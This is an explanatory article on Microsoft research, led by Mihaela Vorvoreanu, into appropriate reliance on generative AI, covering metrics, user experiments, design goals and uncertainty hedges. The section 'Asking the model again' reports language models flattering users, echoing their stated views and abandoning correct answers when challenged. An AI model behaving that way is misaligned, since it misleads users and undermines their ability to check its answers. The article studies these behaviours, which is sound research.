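# Mihaela Vorvoreanu on appropriate reliance on generative AI and large language models

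## The Microsoft reports and what they mean by appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance on AI means accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Researchers in human-computer interaction study it because every AI system makes mistakes that people need to catch. Engineers asked much the same question about automation long before chatbots existed, but generative AI, which produces new text, images or code on request, has made it harder to answer. The best-known generative systems are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train these models on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the models write answers one token at a time. A likely continuation can be false, so models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations.

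Mihaela Vorvoreanu was a professor of user-experience (UX) design before she led UX research and responsible-AI education in Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics. Microsoft's biography credits her with creating one of the first undergraduate programmes in UX design, at Purdue University. Her early work at Microsoft included guidelines for how AI features should behave towards people, which grew into the HAX Toolkit, a set of design tools. According to *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), an interview by the University of Washington's Global Innovation Exchange, she is now a principal applied scientist at Microsoft. She also teaches at the university.

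Her work on reliance appears in four Microsoft technical reports. In *Overreliance on AI* (2022), she and first author Samir Passi, a user researcher at Microsoft, reviewed about 60 papers on how people come to accept wrong outputs, how to measure the problem, what damage it does and what reduces it. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (March 2024), Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu did the same for generative AI with about 50 papers. Both reviews mostly report other people's experiments.

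In the report *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (March 2025) drew lessons from their own work on Microsoft products and derived three design goals from the obstacles they had seen. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (2025) turns those goals into a procedure for product teams. Microsoft's credits for the framework vary. An earlier record lists Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil as its authors, another page adds Dhanorkar, and the framework itself lists six lead contributors. The best source for Vorvoreanu's own wording is a short talk from September 2024, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, which she gave on behalf of the cross-company working group she was leading.

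### Four cases, and three harms

Passi and colleagues base their definition on whether the output is correct and whether the user accepts it, which gives four cases.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is incorrect** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Reliance in this sense is observable behavior, while trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, whose measures the Microsoft authors adopt. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Another may trust the adviser in general but reject one particular suggestion. The page of Microsoft's *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative*, which Vorvoreanu leads, blurs the distinction by describing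 overreliance as "over-trusting" outputs and accepting them even when they are incorrect. The difference matters when reading experiments, because a fall in reported trust does not show that anyone accepted fewer wrong answers.

According to the 2024 report, people overrely when they underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's, and underrely when they make the opposite misjudgement. This is a hypothesis about why the errors happen. The table doesn't depend on it, because someone can judge their own accuracy and the system's correctly and still accept a wrong answer.

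Vorvoreanu's own definition of overreliance is slightly wider. In her talk, she includes accepting outputs that are "incorrect or incomplete", and the 2025 framework contains the same phrase. Incomplete outputs are a common failure. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one paragraph that mattered. Vorvoreanu points out that the usual notice that AI content might be incorrect gives users no reason to look for what is missing.

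As for consequences, Passi and colleagues list three:

- **Poor joint performance.** Citing a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, they write that overreliance and under-reliance both lead a person and an AI together to do worse than either would alone.
- **Ineffective human oversight.** Governments and companies often put a person in charge of catching the system's mistakes, and the arrangement fails if that person accepts them.
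- **Product abandonment.** Users form a mental model early, meaning their understanding of what the system can do and where it fails. If the model is wrong it wears away their trust over time, and eventually they stop using the product.

Abandonment mainly harms the vendor, a concern that is perhaps to be expected in guidance for product teams. Of the claims, the one about joint performance can be tested most directly by experiment, and it turns out to be too strong as a general rule.

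### Judging the result or judging the policy

The table assumes a ground truth, meaning that someone knows the right answer independently of the AI, and it assumes that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues observe that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance make both assumptions, and that neither holds for generative AI. Suppose a model drafts a travel plan with nine sensible stops and one museum that has closed. A user who keeps the nine and drops the museum has relied on the plan appropriately, but no single cell of the table describes what happened. If the request was for a persuasive cover letter, there may be no right answer at all. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing measures, and adds that models tend to flatter their users' existing beliefs, so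 people may take a partly correct or subjective answer as definitive.

To address this problem, the Microsoft authors draw on *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper mainly about when an AI's explanations help people make decisions. It distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Under outcome-graded reliance, which the table describes, accepting an output was appropriate if the output proved correct. Under strategy-graded reliance, accepting it was appropriate if the user could expect beforehand that the AI would probably do better than they would on that task.

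Their example is a task where the human has historically been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. The human is unsure and accepts the AI's recommendation, but this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. This counts as overreliance if it is graded by outcome, but most people would agree that accepting the recommendation was the right strategy.

Passi and colleagues present this distinction as an answer to the problem of partly correct outputs, which is not quite what Fok and Weld argue. Fok and Weld object that reliance can be graded by outcome only after the event, too late to guide anybody, and that identical decisions can receive opposite grades. They imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as "appropriate" in the first case and "inappropriate"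 in the second, although nobody could have told the cases apart. These objections are about luck, which is a different problem from a half-right travel plan. Grading the strategy does help when the right answer is not yet known, since the user can act on a track record. But someone must have built that record by checking answers, and for a travel plan or a letter, someone must first decide what counts as a good one.

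The outcome also depends a good deal on what the user bases their expectation on. A user who knows only past accuracy can do no better than always defer to whichever party, user or system, has the better record. A user who looks at the particular case can do better. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who leave the camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Mental models matter in the Microsoft account for this reason, since a user can follow a good strategy only with a roughly accurate idea of where the system fails. Fok and Weld warn that joint performance may drop if the user's estimates are poor.

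Passi and colleagues call judging reliance by its outcomes "ineffective for GenAI", but they still do it. Their main definition of appropriate reliance is still about accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, as is the definition in the 2025 framework. The measures they recommend are also outcome measures.

### Putting a number on it

They measure reliance with two percentages. Correct AI reliance is the share of correct outputs that the user agrees with, and correct self-reliance is the share of incorrect outputs that the user disagrees with. Together they form a metric called Appropriateness of Reliance, which they say reaches its best value of 1 when both percentages are 100. Since hardly anyone will achieve that, they suggest a simpler practical test, which counts reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone.

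They take the metric from Schemmer and colleagues, but the original is different in ways that change the results. Schemmer and colleagues begin by criticising exactly the pair of percentages that the Microsoft authors use. If a user agrees with a correct output, the user may have weighed the advice well, or may simply have held the same view already. To tell these apart they have each participant answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

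- *Relative AI reliance* = cases where the user starts wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and receives correct advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* = cases where the user starts right, receives incorrect advice and keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the user starts right and receives incorrect advice.

Schemmer and colleagues define Appropriateness of Reliance as the pair of these ratios, which they do not merge into one score. They define appropriate reliance itself as a yes-or-no state, reached when the human and the AI together perform better than either does alone. The "more practical" alternative in the Microsoft synthesis is therefore the original paper's definition. The synthesis is also slightly inconsistent, because it describes correct self-reliance as a case where the user's initial answer was right but measures it with a percentage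 that ignores initial answers.

An invented example shows how much this matters. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers and rejects the other 4, getting those questions wrong. The user also accepts 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and rejects the other 8, answering those 8 questions correctly without help. The user had written down their own answers beforehand and got 60 right, 50 on questions the AI got right and 10 on questions it got wrong.

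| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance (Passi and colleagues) | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| Correct self-reliance (Passi and colleagues) | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Relative self-reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Joint accuracy | 76 + 8 of 100 | 84% |

The pair scores 84%, against 80% for the AI and 60% for the user, and so passes the simpler test. Yet the user accepted 12 of the AI's 20 errors, and a correct self-reliance of 40% looks like serious overreliance, so the two measures in the same Microsoft report disagree. Overreliance doesn't always make a pair perform worse than either would alone, despite what the list of harms suggests. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio shows why the user does so badly on one measure and so well on another. In 10 of the 12 accepted errors, the user had no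 right answer to abandon, and in the other two the user gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The user still gave 12 wrong answers, and if each were a drug dose, the harm would be the same whether or not the user had first had the right one.

The finer measure can show whether people rely on AI too much or too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept a correct first answer about 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer only about 30% of the time when the AI was right. Their main problem was under-reliance. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because it barely changed, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after.

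The joint-performance test has its own weakness, which appears when the AI is very accurate. A user who always accepts the 99.999% AI's answers scores 99.999%, the same as the AI alone. This is not appropriate reliance by Schemmer and colleagues' definition, though it plainly is by Fok and Weld's strategy grading. The better the system, the less a user can add, and the more often the test will fail people who are behaving sensibly. Fok and Weld nevertheless prefer to measure overall performance, and suggest that researchers either grade strategies or drop the term "appropriate reliance".

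None of these measures works for an output that is partly right. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked around this by planting the errors themselves. They had 77 participants solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible misinformation. They measured overreliance by how much of the misinformation reached the final submission. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and from these logs they identified five behavioural patterns. Participants who overrelied little tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they had pasted. Those who overrelied heavily skipped that careful reading, returned to the chatbot repeatedly and copied whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated and asked the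 chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the false answer.

The results are correlations, and the participants were recruited at two universities and had an average age of 22. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish. That pressure probably increased copying, but it also resembles the conditions under which many people use these tools at work.

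## Why people accept wrong answers from language models

Passi and colleagues trace overreliance on generative AI to how much a model can write and how fast. It can draft an email, a program or a travel plan in seconds, but checking the draft takes time and mental effort. Researchers call this the verification cost, and it grows with the length of the draft. An autocomplete suggestion has only a few words to judge, but checking a three-day itinerary means looking up every opening time and train connection. Faced with that much work, many people instead take easily noticed qualities, namely the text's fluency, its length and how quickly it appeared, as signs of accuracy. They become more confident in the answer than they should be, which gives them even less reason to check it.

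Good prose is weak evidence of knowledge, because a person who writes two smooth, detailed pages on a medical question has usually had to learn something first. It is much weaker evidence when a language model wrote the pages, because a model can write false text as smoothly as true text.

Passi and colleagues support some of these steps better than others. They cite work by Tankelevitch and colleagues on the mental demands of generative AI as evidence for the extra effort. Their example for the shortcuts is a 2010 study by Topolinski and Reber on the relation between how quickly a solution follows a problem and how true it seems. The study is most directly relevant to speed, and it was published long before ChatGPT was released. They cite nothing for the last step, from misplaced confidence to less checking.

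### Two experiments with false answers

Liao and Sundar tested style more directly in *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 experiment with 477 participants. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Penn State's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to chattiness suppressing the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. They measured trust, but not how many people would have acted on the advice.

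*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model was almost always wrong.

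The first experiment used the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later ones used recorded answers. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Experiments 3 and 4 reminded them of this at every question, and experiment 4 also displayed the advice automatically, much as search engines now display AI summaries. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

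| Experiment | Participants | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own, so the advice did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

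Participants in experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so as a group their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and the share of right answers fell to 10%. This helps to explain why money did so little to bring back "I don't know". When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, anyone who is more than 50% sure can expect to gain money by answering. Participants who had both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. Money did make people a little warier of the AI. In experiment 3, it reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%.

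Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. That goes too far, because the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. Someone whose usual chatbot is mostly right may have been following a good policy in an experiment designed to make it fail, and under Fok and Weld's strategy grading that reliance would be appropriate. The experiments show how readily people accept a wrong answer once one is available, but not whether AI leaves people better or worse informed overall, since that depends on how often the advice is right.

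### Asking the model again

Asking the model again is an easy way to check an answer, but Passi and colleagues describe three model behaviors that make this check unreliable, citing studies from 2022 to 2024.

- **Different answers to the same prompt.** A user who gets two answers knows that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe.
- **Backing down.** Models often apologise and change a correct answer when a user challenges it. In the synthesis's example, a model first locates the Taj Mahal correctly and then, after "Are you sure?", moves it to Australia.
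- **Echoing the user.** In one study, more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched views that users had described when introducing themselves. A user who hints at the answer they expect may simply get it back.

Models from late 2025 still often backed down when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then challenged every answer. After "Are you sure?", OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132. After "You are wrong!", Claude did worse, with 49 correct answers to GPT-5.2's 114. Google's Gemini 3 Pro always stayed within five of its original 169. Claude's total barely changed after "Are you sure?" because it corrected 10 wrong answers and replaced 9 right ones with wrong ones, so a user who saw it change an answer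 learned almost nothing about which answer was right.

A reasoned objection can have the same effect as a bare challenge. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models arguments for wrong options after the models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the other models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3%. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the models easier to sway.

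Repeated questioning can make one model abandon a right answer, yet fail to make another correct a wrong one. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested 81 wrong answers that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already repeated once when asked again. Asking further, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but a user who already knows the answer has no need to ask.

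Developers have since replaced the commercial models in these tests, and the tested models differed too much from one another to predict how their successors behave. The synthesis's evidence for the other two behaviors is from 2022 and 2023. Chatbots normally choose each token with some randomness, so they should still sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. The 90% figure is for models several generations old and doesn't show how often current ones echo their users.

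### Expertise, repeated exchanges and type of task

Passi and colleagues name three factors that may affect how much people overrely. The first is expertise. Experts may know enough to check an output, and novices will probably need more help and reminders. This is plausible, but the synthesis gives no results from the four papers it cites here, which include a survey of programmers by Liang and colleagues.

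The second factor is whether the user has a single exchange with the model or a longer conversation. Passi and colleagues cite Bowman and colleagues (2022) for the claim that several turns can help people judge whether an answer is correct. In Liu and colleagues' logs, however, the heaviest overreliers kept returning to the chatbot, and some accepted a false answer after questioning it. A longer conversation presumably helps only if later answers contain information the user can test.

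On type of task, they cite two studies. In Prather and colleagues (2023), college students accepted several incorrect suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, without reviewing them properly. In Chen and Chan (2023), people who used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements stuck closely to its first draft and produced less varied copy. Copy can be less varied without being wrong, so the second result hardly counts as overreliance by the authors' own definition. The two studies also can't show how much the task itself matters, because the participants and tools differed along with the task. The authors say only that each of the three factors "may" matter, which is as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

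### From three barriers to three goals

The design advice, by contrast, comes from research by Vorvoreanu's own team at Microsoft. In her September 2024 talk, she described three barriers the team had found. She did not say how many people took part, and in the abstract of their 2025 report, she and her colleagues add only that the barriers appeared in "multiple studies". The barriers are best read as the experience of people who have watched many users.

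The first barrier is that most people, including advanced users, think of generative AI as a kind of web search. A search engine lists existing pages, whereas a model composes new text that may not appear on any page. This misunderstanding has become harder to correct because many chatbots now search the web before answering, which makes it partly true.

The second barrier is that people are not inclined to verify answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the best available count of what users do. The study used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Of 368,644 replies to an answer that could be checked, 28.7% questioned or disputed it. That is more than Vorvoreanu's description might suggest, but the figure is an imperfect measure of verification. It counts "Are you sure?" as a check, and a user who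 disputes an answer may already have known it was wrong. It also leaves out anyone who took the answer and never wrote back, as well as any checks made outside the chat. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because bad code fails more visibly than bad writing.

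Most products address this barrier with a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, which Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker". She considers it partially useful because people seem to have learned the message, but she objects that it doesn't mention incomplete answers.

Liao and Sundar's experiment suggests that a warning icon does little even against plain errors. Some participants saw a small icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before going on, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had neither. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked. When the check was optional, nearly half used it. Those who chose to click may have been more skeptical to begin with, and because every answer was false, the experiment couldn't show how checking affects trust in true ones. Still, people are supposedly disinclined to verify, and nearly half did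 so when it took one click, so part of what looks like disinclination may be a reaction to the effort involved.

Vorvoreanu's third barrier is that many people find it difficult to verify AI outputs. For example, in Biswas and Lin's records, about 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the matches in a small manual audit were false, and the second may be too low, because the saved conversations don't preserve every link. After correcting for the false matches, there are still about 16 answers that appeal to authority for each one that contains a web address.

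Vorvoreanu cites an opinion piece by Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, who point out that generative AI requires of ordinary people a level of vigilance previously expected only of highly trained professionals such as airline pilots. She asks how people can get the benefits of generative AI without as much mental effort as a pilot, which means knowing which answers to check, rather than checking all of them, and being able to check them quickly. Microsoft's 2025 framework turns each barrier into a design goal.

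| Barrier in the 2024 talk | Goal in the 2025 framework | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| People think of the tools as web search | Create realistic mental models | Introductions at first use, disclaimers, tooltips, messages while the user waits |
| People are not inclined to verify | Signal to users when to verify | Uncertainty expressions, confirmation dialogues, time to think |
| Verifying is difficult | Facilitate verification | Sources and explanations that are easy to find |

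The second goal only partly addresses its barrier. A signal helps people who would check if they knew where to look, but does little for people who see no need to check or don't care enough about the result. The first goal relies on teaching users, inside the product, what the system can do, how often it fails and roughly how it works. Microsoft tells teams to test whether users have understood, for example, that the system generates content and doesn't merely retrieve it. Disclaimers are still recommended, but they should say more than the warning sticker, covering the types of mistake and their frequency. It is less clear whether such teaching changes what people accept, and Marcoccia and colleagues list this as an open question.

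### Assessing the risk in a product

Under the framework, teams assess three things before they design anything. The first is what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how often it makes them, and how easily users can detect them. Teams learn this through systematic measurement, user feedback and red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). The second is the impact of accepting a mistake, which can range from lost productivity to physical harm and should be judged separately for low-stakes and high-stakes uses. The third is who the users are. Microsoft lists low AI literacy, lack of expertise in the subject, unfamiliarity with the task and high general trust in AI as factors that raise the risk that users will accept mistakes.

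The worked example is a fictional "product X", which generates business documents. The team rates the risk as high because information missing from a document could lead people to make costly decisions, and the expected users know little about AI and are new to their jobs. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline that would follow, and gives an example about a company that lost millions by relying on faulty AI-generated data. The exercise helps a team think about a specific failure, but "high" has no defined scale or threshold, so two teams could rate the same product differently.

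Microsoft limits the framework to content grounded in a reliable data source, such as a specialised database or web search results. Users can check answers against the source, which avoids much of the difficulty with outputs that have no known right answer, though web search results can be unreliable. The limit excludes much ordinary use, including questions that a model answers from its training alone, as Step 3.5 Flash did with the film questions.

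### Will better models remove the problem?

According to the framework, this design work still matters as models improve and make fewer mistakes, because rare mistakes "might be harder to detect" and even infrequent ones can do serious damage.

Despite this reply, the objection is right about the number of wrong answers accepted per question. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in every 100 answers and its user catches half, so five get through. If a new version makes one mistake in 100, only one gets through even if the user checks nothing. The user would accept more errors with the new version only if they had been catching more than nine in ten of the old ones, and nothing in the 2026 experiments suggests that people catch that many.

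The reply is stronger where a single mistake matters. In the example, the user of the new version no longer catches any errors, so an organisation that relies on that person to stop a wrong drug dose has lost its safeguard without noticing. People may also give a better model more work and more important work. If they ask it for five times as many answers, as many errors will get through as before.

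The framework cites no study for its note that people check less as mistakes become rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues refer to older research on automation, reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey in 2010, in which people scrutinised automated aids less as their trust grew. Their own film questions show how this could happen with chatbots. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently right about five of the questions, but all of them failed on the sixth, about the vehicle that a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had just seen several correct answers would have had little reason to doubt that one. The participants never faced this situation, because the advice they received was almost always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that the effect of usually correct advice is still untested.

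## Telling users how uncertain the model is

Under Microsoft's framework, product teams should signal to users when to verify an answer. They can do this with an uncertainty expression, which may be a number, a color or a phrase. Passi and colleagues focus on two forms, colored highlights on uncertain parts of the text and hedges in ordinary words, and recommend experimenting with both. They also tell teams to explain to users that a model's uncertainty can be associated with errors but isn't the same as a high chance of error. The experiments support this distinction.

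### Highlighting doubtful words

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, given the text so far. The generation probability is the probability it assigned to the token it writes. Suppose a user asks how long a car is, and the model assigns "191" inches a probability of 0.45, "186" a probability of 0.30, and splits the remaining 0.25 among other numbers. If it writes "191", an interface could color that number red because its generation probability is below 0.5.

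Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested such highlights on people choosing a delivery vehicle. Participants had to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, without highlights, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Those using the AI tool took half as long and were about as accurate on routine comparisons. The last comparison included a car for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again.

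In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool. For some of them, the tool showed a number in red if its generation probability was 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% chose correctly without highlights, 53% with red highlights and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable numbers in green. The red marks prompted people to ask again. Among those who began with a complete question, 15 of 31 people with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without.

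The researchers made the red marks mostly coincide with errors by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult comparison. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a good signal, but not that generation probabilities usually provide one. Even with this help, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong car.

Highlights did much worse in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers each corrected three flawed Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no highlights, one had them on improbable tokens, and one had them on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

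| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. Passi and colleagues add that the edit highlights led to code that performed better on the tests, but that difference was not statistically significant.

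One of the programs, which converted numbers to base 7, put a stray zero on the end of every result. The edit highlights marked only that zero. The probability highlights marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", all of them correct. A low generation probability means that the model had several plausible ways to continue, and in code many of them are equally good. A new variable, for example, can have almost any name. The probability highlights also don't mark mistakes that the model makes with high probability. The edit highlights were more useful because they showed the programmer what to change.

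This may also explain why probability highlights worked for cars. Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted only measurements, and a car has one correct length. If a model spreads its probability over several lengths, at most one can be right. Several variable names, however, can all be right.

The edit highlights, however, were close to an answer key, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had already watched six programmers correct each program and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has yet corrected, perhaps from records of how programmers edited similar code. People may also assume that unmarked text is safe. Deleting the stray zero made the base-7 program pass every test, but the program still failed in one rare case. Three of the nine programmers who had edit highlights on that program submitted it in this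 state, about the same share as in the other conditions, but they did so sooner. The numbers are too small to show whether the highlights made them careless.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Vorvoreanu co-authored *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the main experiment on expressing uncertainty in words. The researchers gave 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Participants could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

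The first group saw AI answers without hedges. For the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, regardless of whether they were correct. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first group.

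| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

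First-person hedges made people less inclined to agree with the system and less confident in its answers, and people were correct more often. Passi and colleagues, who cite the study as an unpublished manuscript, warn that such hedges may also make the task take longer. In the published comparison, however, the groups with and without hedges took almost the same time.

The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, and none was significant. But the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedging groups directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group shows a larger effect for impersonal hedges, which cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant drop. First-person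 hedges cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

A possible explanation is that first-person hedges make people doubt the whole system, including the answers it did not hedge. About 21% of the participants who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group.

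These last two figures come from an exploratory analysis. Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan to test agreement, confidence, accuracy and time, but not to split the results by whether the AI was right. The finding that hedges reduce overreliance depends on that split, so it is more tentative than the finding that they raise accuracy. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. Much overreliance remained even with the hedge, since people without AI got 64.7% right on the questions that the system answered wrongly.

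### A warning needs somewhere to lead

Part of the benefit probably came from people checking the answers. With first-person hedges, the share of answers for which people reported doing their own web search rose from 23% to 34%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied people who could not search the web. Across several experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

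The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher internal probability 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Participants were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence without helping them tell right from wrong. This is more direct evidence that people take length as a sign of accuracy than anything the Microsoft synthesis cites.

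Steyvers and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if hedges matched the model's internal probability. They assigned hedges without regard to that probability, then kept only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Many of the questions required specialist knowledge that they lacked. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people little when they have no better one available, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web and the car buyers could ask again.

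### Why the warning must follow the errors

Badly placed hedges can make users reject right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and users accept 90% of its answers whether or not they are correct. They accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a hedge on every answer cuts acceptance to 70%, users avoid 4 errors but lose 16 right answers. If the model instead hedges only 25 answers, and users accept 50% of those and 90% of the rest, the result depends on which 25 it hedges.

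| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 18 | – | – |
| Hedge on every answer | 56 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| Hedge on 25 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Hedge on 15 wrong and 10 right answers | 68 | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Because the model gives four right answers for every wrong one, an uninformative hedge makes users lose four right answers for every error they avoid. If the model were right 95% of the time, they would lose 19, so this kind of hedge does more harm as models improve. A user who looks the answer up and finds the right one loses only time.

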